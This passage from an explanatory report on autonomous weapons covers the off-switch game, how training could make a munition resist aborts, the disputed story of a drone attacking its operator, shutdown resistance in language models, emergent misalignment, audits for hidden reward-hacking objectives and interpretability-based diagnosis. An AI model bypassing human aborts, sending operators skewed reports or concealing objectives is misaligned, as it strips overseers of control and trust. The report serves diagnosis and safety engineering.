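defer to the human: 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.3 × (−20) = 6.35

The machine no longer defers. On its own figures the human would wrongly block many good actions and prevent few bad ones. It takes both changes to produce this result:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time |
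| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.35 |

If the human errs 30% of the time, the machine stops deferring once its probability that acting is right passes about 0.82. At 0.95, it defers only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time. These figures assume the human errs equally often whatever is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive than it is here.

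A machine is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the 0.95 is the machine's own estimate. If the true probability is still 0.6, acting at once is worth −2 and deferring to the error-prone human is worth 1.8, so the machine bypasses the human when the human is useful. The ground station that counted every silenced radar as a success would cause this kind of overconfidence, because each fishing boat hit by a munition would raise the estimate.

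Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, while one with too little confidence keeps asking and so is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version in which the human sends a message about their preferences. If the human is imperfect, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof does not show that uncertainty is enough to ensure this.

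The game also assumes that a stop command carries information. If the human pressed the button at random, the machine would never do better by deferring than by taking the better of two options, acting or switching itself off. An enemy who can send false aborts makes real ones less informative. The basic game also assumes that the human is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. A munition has other sources because it carries sensors.

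### What a weapon would need to learn this

The machine in the off-switch game calculates how a human will respond, but a real weapon may not. A network that scores radar signals has no variable for the operator and no action that affects the abort link, so the game's reasoning can't occur in it. Some weapons have no operator to model. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), citing the New York Times, describes a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to an operator. Its designers had built it so that nobody could call it off in flight.

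Trial and error can make a weapon harder to switch off under fewer assumptions than the game requires. The weapon's software must learn from reward, interruptions during learning must reduce that reward, and some action available to the software must affect how often interruptions happen. Suppose munitions that fly low behind hills lose their radio link more often. If a munition keeps attacking without a link, its low flights will include fewer aborts and more completed attacks, so a learning rule could come to favour low flight even if nothing in the software represents an operator. If the munition never attacks without a link, flying low brings no extra reward. The designers' rule for what the weapon does when it loses its link therefore also affects what it learns.

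The other main objection is that a hardware cut-off, such as a separate timer on the firing circuit, works regardless of what the software has learned. This seems to answer the concern for any limit fixed before launch, but it is a weaker answer when a person has to decide to use the cut-off, because that person often relies on the weapon's reports. If engineers trained the reporting software on a reward that fell with every abort, it could learn to send reports that lead to fewer aborts, such as high confidence scores for doubtful targets. Engineers can avoid this by keeping abort decisions out of the reward for anything that affects the operator's display.

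Engineers can also look for the problem without understanding the network. They could train two copies in simulation, one with frequent aborts and one with none, then compare the routes, targets and reports each produces when nobody interrupts. If the training method is safely interruptible and training has gone on long enough, the two should perform about equally well. A copy that has come to favour weak-signal routes should stand out, at least in the situations the engineers think to simulate.

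### The drone said to have attacked its operator

The best-known example of a weapon resisting its operator never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) quotes him as saying of a drone that "we were training it in simulation" to identify and target surface-to-air missiles. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying the missiles, but the operator sometimes told it not to, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

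The story spread quickly after the society published a summary. On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", explaining that he considered the outcome plausible anyway. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

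So the story is no evidence that a weapon has done this, but it can still illustrate the mechanism. For the events to happen as told, someone would have to build the operator and the tower into the simulator as objects the drone could destroy, and the scoring would have to treat the lack of a reply as permission to strike. In the version that Air Force Times reports, however, a human was supposed to give final authorisation for each strike. A drone that needed approval before firing would earn no more points after killing the only person who could give it.

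Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught it. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomy, was also sceptical, but he told the publication that systems trained by reinforcement learning often do surprising things. In his experience, they take instructions literally or find loopholes in the scoring, like a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, and rarely turn on a controller out of some higher understanding. Scharre's distinction seems right, but a loophole that happened to remove an operator's control would be dangerous even without such understanding.

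### From general arguments to weapon controllers

Some researchers argue that resistance to shutdown should be common, because a system that is off can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Thorstad replies that this does not follow for a system with several goals. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. A machine that gives weight to people's wishes may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Thorstad is disputing the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he does not address weapons, and his reply applies less to a narrow controller. If the controller is rewarded only for silencing radars, training gives no weight to the operator's wishes unless the designers add it.

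In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some language models resisted shutdown in artificial test settings, although clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance.

The implications for a munition are unclear. Language models learn from human writing, including a good deal about machines and off switches, and they respond to written requests. A controller that turns radar signals into headings has not learned from writing or requests, so it may be less likely to resist an abort in a way that looks deliberate. But nobody can fix it by rewording an instruction either. Its response to an abort depends on the reward, the learning rule and the interruptions in its training data.

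The gap is narrower for robots that run on large pretrained models of images and language, like the robot arms in the forgetting experiments. A weapon built on such a model could carry over what the model had learned about shutdown, and later training could change that again. Its engineers would have to test how the weapon responds to abort commands after every update, including updates meant only to improve target recognition.

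## Finding the cause of a change inside a neural network

Engineers who test a weapon after every update can learn that its behaviour has changed without learning why. To correct the behaviour with any confidence, they need to understand the cause well enough to repair it and to predict how far the change extends.

Suppose first that the loitering munition runs on hand-written rules, and that it attacks fishing boats because a programmer typed 300 instead of 3,000 as the minimum pulse rate for an air-defence radar. An engineer replays the recorded signal, reproduces the attack, and steps through the code to the comparison that wrongly accepted the boat's radar. The version history shows who changed the number and when. She restores the correct value, reruns the tests and checks what else in the program uses it. Bugs in hand-written code can still take months to find, particularly when they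 depend on the exact timing of several processors, but there is usually a faulty instruction, and reading it explains the error.

A retrained network has no such instruction. The code that multiplies and adds is the same before and after, and only the weights differ. The engineer's five steps still apply, but most of them get harder:

| Step | With a wrong number in the code | With changed weights | Tools |
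| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce | Replay the recorded signal | The replay also needs the exact weights and memory from that moment | Saved copies, simulators |
| Localise | Find the comparison that let the boat through | Millions of weights may each have moved a little | Comparing versions, altering internal signals |
| Attribute | Look up who changed the number | Nobody chose the weights, so the cause lies in the data, the reward or the training method | Influence functions, retraining without suspect data |
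| Repair | Restore the number | Retraining moves other weights too | Retraining, rollback, steering |
| Confirm | Rerun the tests and check what else uses the number | No list exists of what else depends on the changed weights | Tests, search for failures, proofs for small networks |

The attack is easiest to reproduce if the network's weights don't change during operation, because the same weights, memory and input give the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. If the munition learns in operation, its weights may have changed again since the attack, so the engineers need a copy of them from the time of the attack.

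One replay reproduces only one attack, so the engineers have to vary the signal to describe the new behaviour. They might change the pulse rate, power and sweep time of the boat's radar, and discover that the network now gives a high score to every radar with a slow sweep, including those on ferries. If the network is reacting to something they don't think to vary, they will misjudge the extent of the problem.

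### Comparing two versions of a network

Suppose the old network scored the fishing boat at 0.62 and the retrained one scores it at 0.90. Comparing the two networks' weights directly would reveal little about which changes raised the score.

A better method is activation patching. The engineer runs the boat's signal through both versions, replaces the old network's values at one layer with the new network's, and then runs the old network's remaining layers. Suppose doing this after layer 2 gives a score of 0.63, after layer 4 gives 0.65, and after layer 6 gives 0.88. Most of the change then arises in layers 5 and 6. This result can mislead if early and late layers changed together, because the old late layers may not process the new values correctly.

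That narrows down where the change is. To find out what those layers now respond to, researchers look for features, which are patterns in a network's internal signals that correspond to something a person can recognise. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a very large set. An engineer can then check which features became more active after retraining.

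A feature that became more active could be a side effect rather than a cause. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the network's internal signals, or subtracting it, while the network runs. If adding the pattern to the old network makes it attack boats, and subtracting it from the new one stops the attacks, the feature probably helps cause the behaviour.

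### Emergent misalignment: a diagnosis that mostly worked

The most complete public diagnosis of this kind concerns language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not the cause.

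Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. To interpret these ten, they looked at the texts that activated each one most.

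The strongest feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Playing a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthened the character and made its other behaviours more likely too.

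Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. In three of the models, they also steered 50 features chosen at random from those that had shifted most, as a control. The best rate of coherent misaligned answers averaged 0.2% or less for these features, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had selected by meaning. In one model, steering a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the retraining had.

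But a feature's rank by size of shift didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so an engineer who picked the feature that shifted most could easily pick the wrong one. In two of the models, the feature that caused misalignment most effectively failed to suppress it across all the subjects tested.

Wang and colleagues reversed the change by retraining the model on only about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of good health advice cut the score to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure-code examples did. Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level even after longer training. Steering a model without retraining it can reverse less of the change. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), retraining on risky financial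 advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20% and 25%.

Comparing features can also give early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal signals before the narrow training could predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. If something similar held for weapons, a programme could screen an update for side effects before installing it.

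Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and had copies of the model from just before and just after a short period of training. Engineers investigating the munition might have all of this if a deliberate update caused the trouble, but they would have less if it had learned for weeks in the field.

### Tracing the change to its training data

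Even when engineers know which features changed, they may not know which experiences changed them. Influence functions are a method from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. They estimate how a network would differ if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. For a training example z and a behaviour f, such as the score that the network gives the fishing boat:

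influence of z on f = −(slope of f) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the loss on z)

The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. Each slope is a list with one entry per weight. The slope of f shows which weight changes would raise the boat's score, and the slope of the loss shows which would make the network do worse on z. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the slope of the loss, so that the network does better on z.

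H is a square table that records how the slope of the overall training loss with respect to each weight changes as each weight changes. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the effect of all the other examples. The more tightly those examples constrain a weight, the less z changes it. A positive result means that counting z more heavily in training would raise the boat's score.

A model with one weight shows the calculation. Its score is the weight times the signal strength, and training minimises the squared error over four examples. Two are fishing radars with strength 1, correctly labelled 0. One is an air-defence radar with strength 2, labelled 1. The last is a fishing radar with strength 1, mislabelled as 1.

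The best weight is 3/7, so a boat with strength 1 scores 0.43. The model's error on the mislabelled example is 0.43 − 1 = −0.57. H here is the sum of the squared strengths, which is 7. The method therefore estimates that removing the example would change the boat's score by −0.57 / 7, or about −0.082. Retraining without it lowers the score by 0.095, to 0.33. The estimate is slightly too small because H still includes the mislabelled example.

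H is a single number for a network with one weight, but for a million weights it has a million million entries, which would fill about 4 terabytes. For large networks, H is too big to store, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, handled models with up to 52 billion weights by assuming that many groups of weights don't interact. They also had to calculate a new slope for each training example they considered, so they searched only part of the data.

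Besides taking a lot of computation, the estimates can be badly wrong. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that removing an example would change the weights only slightly. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the training method and the test case.

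Learning during operation breaks these assumptions more thoroughly. The munitions' engagement threshold never settled, and each attack made the next borderline attack possible. The formula leaves out the fact that some later attacks would not have happened without the early ones.

For a small network, it may be simpler to retrain without the suspect data. Suppose an update used 64 batches of new recordings and one of them caused the change. The engineers retrain without half the batches, see whether the boat's score falls, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. They find the batch after six rounds of retraining. The search can go wrong if two batches can each cause the change alone, because leaving out only one of them makes no difference.

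Vetter and colleagues tried a less demanding method on their language models. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features behind the misalignment. The top documents often dealt with villains, domination and manipulation, which made them a plausible explanation. But training models on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment. It appeared, at rates up to about 10%, only after another language model had written new questions and answers based on the documents. The documents were also only stand-ins for the models' original training data, which is secret. For a weapon, this is a good reason to treat a list of suspicious recordings as hypotheses, and to retrain with and without them before blaming any.

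### Audits in which nobody knows what to look for

After the munition attacks a fishing boat, its engineers know of one behaviour to investigate. They may also want to find out what else has changed, without knowing which behaviours to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that grade models during training. They invented 52 such flaws, including a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model also learned to exploit some flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and it did not readily disclose this behaviour.

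Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams analysed the model's features, talked to the model and searched the training data. The result is therefore good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence that investigators can find a hidden objective from the weights alone, and it comes from only one model and four teams.

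Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to run many more trials. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. The investigator could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

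Tools that look inside the network did less well. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were only weakly trained not to confess, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and were more strongly trained not to confess, no tool of any kind improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

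Some individual cases were striking successes. In one, sparse autoencoder features about government and regulation led the investigator to question the model about AI policy, and the investigator found the planted bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. In another case, the features were clearly about competitive programming, but the investigator still asked the wrong questions. Some of the failures were therefore due to the investigator, a small language model that often didn't use helpful tools. A better investigator might do much better with the same tools.

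The way a behaviour was planted also affects what the tools find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 such models with the logit lens, a method that translates a network's intermediate calculations into the words they make most likely. It worked better on models whose general abilities had survived the planting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often engineers would find a change that a weapon had developed on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural changes could be harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant a behaviour tends to alter a small and recognisable part of a network.

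### Repairing superhuman Go programs

Language models are very different from a munition that chooses where to fly. Programs that play the board game Go are somewhat more similar, since they choose a sequence of actions against an opponent and learn largely by trial and error. They also show what can happen at the last two steps, repair and confirmation.

KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually did not react until it was too late to save the stones. A strong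 amateur learned the method and used it without a computer's help. The method also worked on other Go programs.

This flaw came from training, not from a later change, so nobody had an earlier, sound version for comparison. Otherwise, the conditions for diagnosis were nearly ideal. The rules of Go are exact, every game leaves a complete record, KataGo's weights are public, and anyone can replay a position as often as they like.

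KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-built positions with such rings to its training. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated many rounds of attack and retraining. The other tested whether the type of network was the cause. KataGo's network combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudged large rings, so the researchers trained a program with a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

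Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. The new attacker won about nine in ten games against the program that had trained on hand-built positions. The program with the different type of network was vulnerable too, so the original type could not fully explain the weakness. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

So engineers can know the exact symptom and train against thousands of examples of it, yet repair only the versions they trained on. A munition retrained on 500 recordings of fishing radars could score perfectly on those and similar recordings and still attack the next unfamiliar boat. Tseng's team found the remaining weakness by training a new opponent against each repaired program. Some of the repairs would have passed a test that used only the old attacks.

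A weapon's engineers may have an easier task than researchers studying a Go program in one respect, because most fishing boats are not trying to exploit a weakness in the weapon, although an enemy who wants the munition to waste itself on decoys would be. Their task is also harder, because no simulator reproduces a coast as exactly as a computer reproduces a Go board.

Retraining may also hide a behaviour without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the network. This fits the robot experiments described earlier, in which a little more training brought back skills that seemed lost. A munition that stops attacking boats after a repair could start again after the next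 update, so inspecting the network is useful at the confirmation step even when behaviour looks normal.

### Where interpretability stands in late 2026

Interpretability researchers have recently become more modest in their aims, and some have become more hopeful about the networks. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others.

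One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude and other AI systems had done things their developers did not want, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, which created a growing need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis. Someone investigating such an incident needs to explain only the incident, not the whole network, and the same would be true in the case of the fishing boat.

Single neurons, the units that each compute one number inside a network, may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. Researchers had largely given up on reading them directly because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly mistaken. From preliminary audits of one open language model, he estimates that, if positive and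 negative signals are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He stresses that these figures depend on what counts as "one thing".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that tracing a model's calculations through its neurons takes no more units than tracing them through sparse autoencoder features. If that holds up, engineers could compare two versions of a network directly, without first training another network to interpret them. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models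 with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

The doubt concerns how many neurons matter at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters at any one moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In larger models, the share of neurons needed was smaller but the number was higher. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

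Both findings can be true, because a person might understand each of 286,000 neurons and still be unable to say why they jointly produced a particular output. Shone and Dunlap found this pattern on a small scale. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons had something recognisable to do with the fact. Engineers seem increasingly able to interpret the parts of a network, and sometimes to find the few that matter for a known change, but nobody can yet rely on finding them for an unknown one.

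### Permanent limits and temporary ones

The claim that engineers cannot find out what changed runs together several obstacles, and better tools would remove only some of them.

Investigators may be unable to tell from a network's weights alone which experiences produced them, because different sequences of experience can lead to the same weights. If the munition learned from radar signals that it never recorded, no future method will recover those signals with certainty.

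Several explanations may also fit a network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Careful controls can expose such false findings, as the random features did in Vetter and colleagues' experiment. But no control can distinguish two explanations that predict the same results for every experiment engineers could run. This may not matter for a repair if both explanations would lead engineers to the same one.

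Tests cover only a finite number of situations, so they can't confirm that a network behaves properly in all of them, and proving that it does can take impractically long. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that, for a common kind of network, this type of proof is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Some proofs are still quick, especially for small networks.

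Most of the other obstacles are temporary or depend on circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator missed behaviours that its own tools had produced evidence of, and better investigators should miss fewer. The team that failed in Anthropic's game lacked access to the weights and the data, which an armed force can obtain by arranging access with its suppliers in advance. None of these methods is fast enough to use during an attack, but engineers could use them beforehand to build an alarm based on a feature they already understood.

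### What carries over to a weapon's networks

Comparing versions, transplanting internal signals, steering, and retraining without suspect data all work on numbers, so engineers can apply them to any neural network, including one that processes radar signals. Each method takes less computation on a small network. Engineers may be able to retrain a recognition network overnight and repeat this dozens of times if necessary, while retraining a large language model from scratch once could take months.

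Image-recognition networks may be particularly easy to inspect. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, with ordinary improvements to its design. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret, and that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are broadly readable. An engineer inspecting a drone's targeting network might find that its "truck" score now depends on wheels, when it used to depend on paint. However, Cammarata's report is one researcher's assessment of one family of networks, based on photographs of everyday things. People instinctively recognise a picture of a wheel but not a pattern of radar pulses, so even a neuron in the munition's network that responds to one clear pattern might be hard to name.

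For small control networks, engineers can sometimes do without interpretation. Katz and colleagues proved that experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, obeyed certain rules for every input in a specified range. Engineers could also run the controller from before and after it adapted on a fine grid of inputs and record where the two versions differ. With five inputs and 100 values for each, there are ten billion combinations, which a computer that tries a million per second would finish in under three hours. With 20 inputs, the same grid would have 10⁴⁰ combinations, too many to check, and an image has thousands of inputs.

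A map of single decisions also leaves out how each decision affects later ones. The munition's heading determines which signals it receives next, so two controllers that differ slightly at each moment may eventually steer it over different villages. Engineers therefore also have to compare whole simulated flights, within the limits of the simulator.

Tools that depend on language do not work on a radar classifier. These include the most successful methods in the auditing tests, which made the target model write text. The mechanism behind emergent misalignment doesn't carry over directly either, because a network trained only on radar pulses has learned no personas from human writing. Retraining could still damage the network's other skills through catastrophic forgetting, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make the network broadly hostile.

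With a weapon that runs on a large pretrained model of images and language, engineers could question the model in words and look for known persona features, at least if they had the weights.

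## Finding the cause across a weapons programme, and returning the weapon to service

Engineers could inspect the munition's network for weeks and find nothing wrong, because the change happened elsewhere. A subcontractor may have updated the radar receiver, a maintainer may have fitted an antenna from a different batch, or a unit at the front may have lowered the engagement threshold because its munitions kept returning without finding anything. In each case the network works as before, but it receives different inputs or other software treats its scores differently.

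### Why a small change elsewhere can matter

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the general problem and calls it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model with several inputs learns how much to rely on each one given the others. If the typical values of one input change, the model's use of all the rest may change too, whether engineers retrain it in one go or let it adapt as it runs.

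In ordinary software, engineers contain such effects with interfaces. The receiver team agrees to deliver a pulse rate in pulses per second, and any receiver that does so is acceptable. But a network can come to depend on properties that the interface doesn't specify. Suppose new receiver firmware removes some noise from the pulse-rate measurements, making every value more accurate. With the old firmware, only expensive military radars appeared to have steady pulse rates, so the network learned to treat steadiness as a sign of a military radar. With the new firmware, fishing radars look steady too, and the network may mistake them for military ones.

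Most small changes do little, so the slogan is an exaggeration, but engineers can't tell from the size of a change whether it matters.

The cause can also be a system's settings or the version in use. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had not loaded one set of identification codes. In a milder case, Anthropic's language model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency was using the general commercial model, not the version tailored for government. An engineer who looked for a change in the model's weights would not have found the cause.

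### From the unit's report to the programme office

Suppose a munition hits a fishing boat on Monday. On Tuesday a second munition starts to dive at another boat, but the operator aborts the attack in time. The munition glides down onto a beach, where a patrol recovers it.

The unit's commander grounds the remaining munitions, which can be done without knowing the cause. The crew saves the ground station's logs and leaves the recovered munition switched on until a maintainer has copied its memory. The maintainer then calculates a checksum for each file, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. Every checksum matches the approved list, which makes tampering unlikely and shows that the stored weights have not drifted. The unit can find out little more on its own.

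The programme office can compare munitions across the fleet. It has 400 in service and finds six attacks or near-attacks on boats in two months, each by a different munition. All six were among the 90 that had both a retrained network and new receiver firmware. If the versions made no difference, that would happen by chance less than once in 8,000 times. But most of those 90 belong to units on this coast, where the boats are, so the fleet's record can't show whether the updates or the surroundings led to the attacks.

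The office sends Tuesday's raw radio recording to the manufacturer, which replays it through all four combinations of old and new. The munition attacks anything that scores 0.80 or more.

| | Old network | Retrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Old receiver firmware** | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| **New receiver firmware** | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Neither update alone would have sent the munition towards the boat. The network's developers had tested their update with the old firmware, and the receiver's subcontractor had tested its new firmware with the old network. Both tests passed, and both companies reported the results honestly. Only the programme office could have ordered a test of the two updates together. It could not have tested every combination of components, though, because ten components with two versions each have 1,024 possible combinations.

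### What someone has to have recorded

The laboratory could run this comparison only because the munition had stored the raw radio signal. If it had stored only the pulse rates that the new firmware calculated, nobody could have found out how the old firmware would have processed the same signal.

| Record | What it allows | If it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version of every component, and settings changed in the field | Rebuilding the munition as it flew | Engineers may test a configuration that never flew |
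| Weights and thresholds at the moment of the attack | Reproducing the score | An archived copy will do for a frozen model, but not for one that learns in operation |
| Raw sensor data | Replaying the signal through different firmware | Engineers can check only the later stages |
| Memory, such as stored tracks | Reproducing decisions that depend on earlier events | The attack may look inexplicable |
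| Commands and messages, with synchronised times | Separating the munition's own judgement from its neighbours' reports | Engineers may blame the wrong machine |
| Training data and settings for each update | Retraining without the suspect data | Engineers can reverse the update but not rebuild it |

Monday's munition is a harder case. An airliner carries a recorder built to survive a crash, but a loitering munition destroys its own records when it works as intended, leaving only the data it transmitted beforehand.

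These are rough estimates of what a radio link could carry. A receiver that takes 100 million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces nearly a terabyte in a 40-minute mission, which is far too much to transmit. A summary of each pulse (its time, frequency, strength and direction) might take 32 bytes. At 10,000 pulses a second, the summaries from the last five seconds total 1.6 megabytes, which a link of one megabit per second carries in about 13 seconds. The weapon could not send them all during a ten-second dive, but it could while flying a 30-second circle before the dive.

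If the model is frozen, the munition needs to add only a checksum to its transmission, because the archive holds the weights. If the munition has changed a million weights by learning in flight, sending them takes another 32 seconds. If it doesn't send them, the explosion destroys the only copy. Engineers could in principle recreate the weights by rerunning the learning from the copy installed at launch, but they would need every example the munition learned from, in the right order, and any random choices the learning program made.

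Individual learning also weakens the programme office's best tool, which is comparing one group of munitions with the rest. If 400 munitions have each learned separately, there are 400 different networks and no group of 90 to compare. The munition on the beach is then only weak evidence about Monday's. A programme can avoid most of this problem by collecting recordings from the whole fleet, training one new version on the ground and flying it with learning turned off. This gives up learning within a mission, which West and colleagues considered unrealistic during contact with the enemy anyway.

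Someone also has to keep the records where investigators can reach them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data, since its operational testing office relies on one managed by a contractor.

### Rolling back without a diagnosis

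The manufacturer's table also shows a quick repair. With the old network restored, the boat scores 0.68 and the munition does not attack it. Engineers can make this repair without knowing anything about steady pulse rates. A rollback like this works if the replaced component introduced the fault, the old version still fits the rest of the weapon, and the conditions in which the old version worked still hold.

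Restarting a weapon is a small rollback, because it returns the software's memory to its initial state. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congressional auditors reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that a small timing error grew the longer the system ran, and that the battery had been running for over 100 hours. Restarting it would have cleared the error. The crew needed almost no understanding of the error to do that, only a usable instruction from people who understood it better. The Army had warned users four days earlier that very long run times could cause a problem, but did not specify how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

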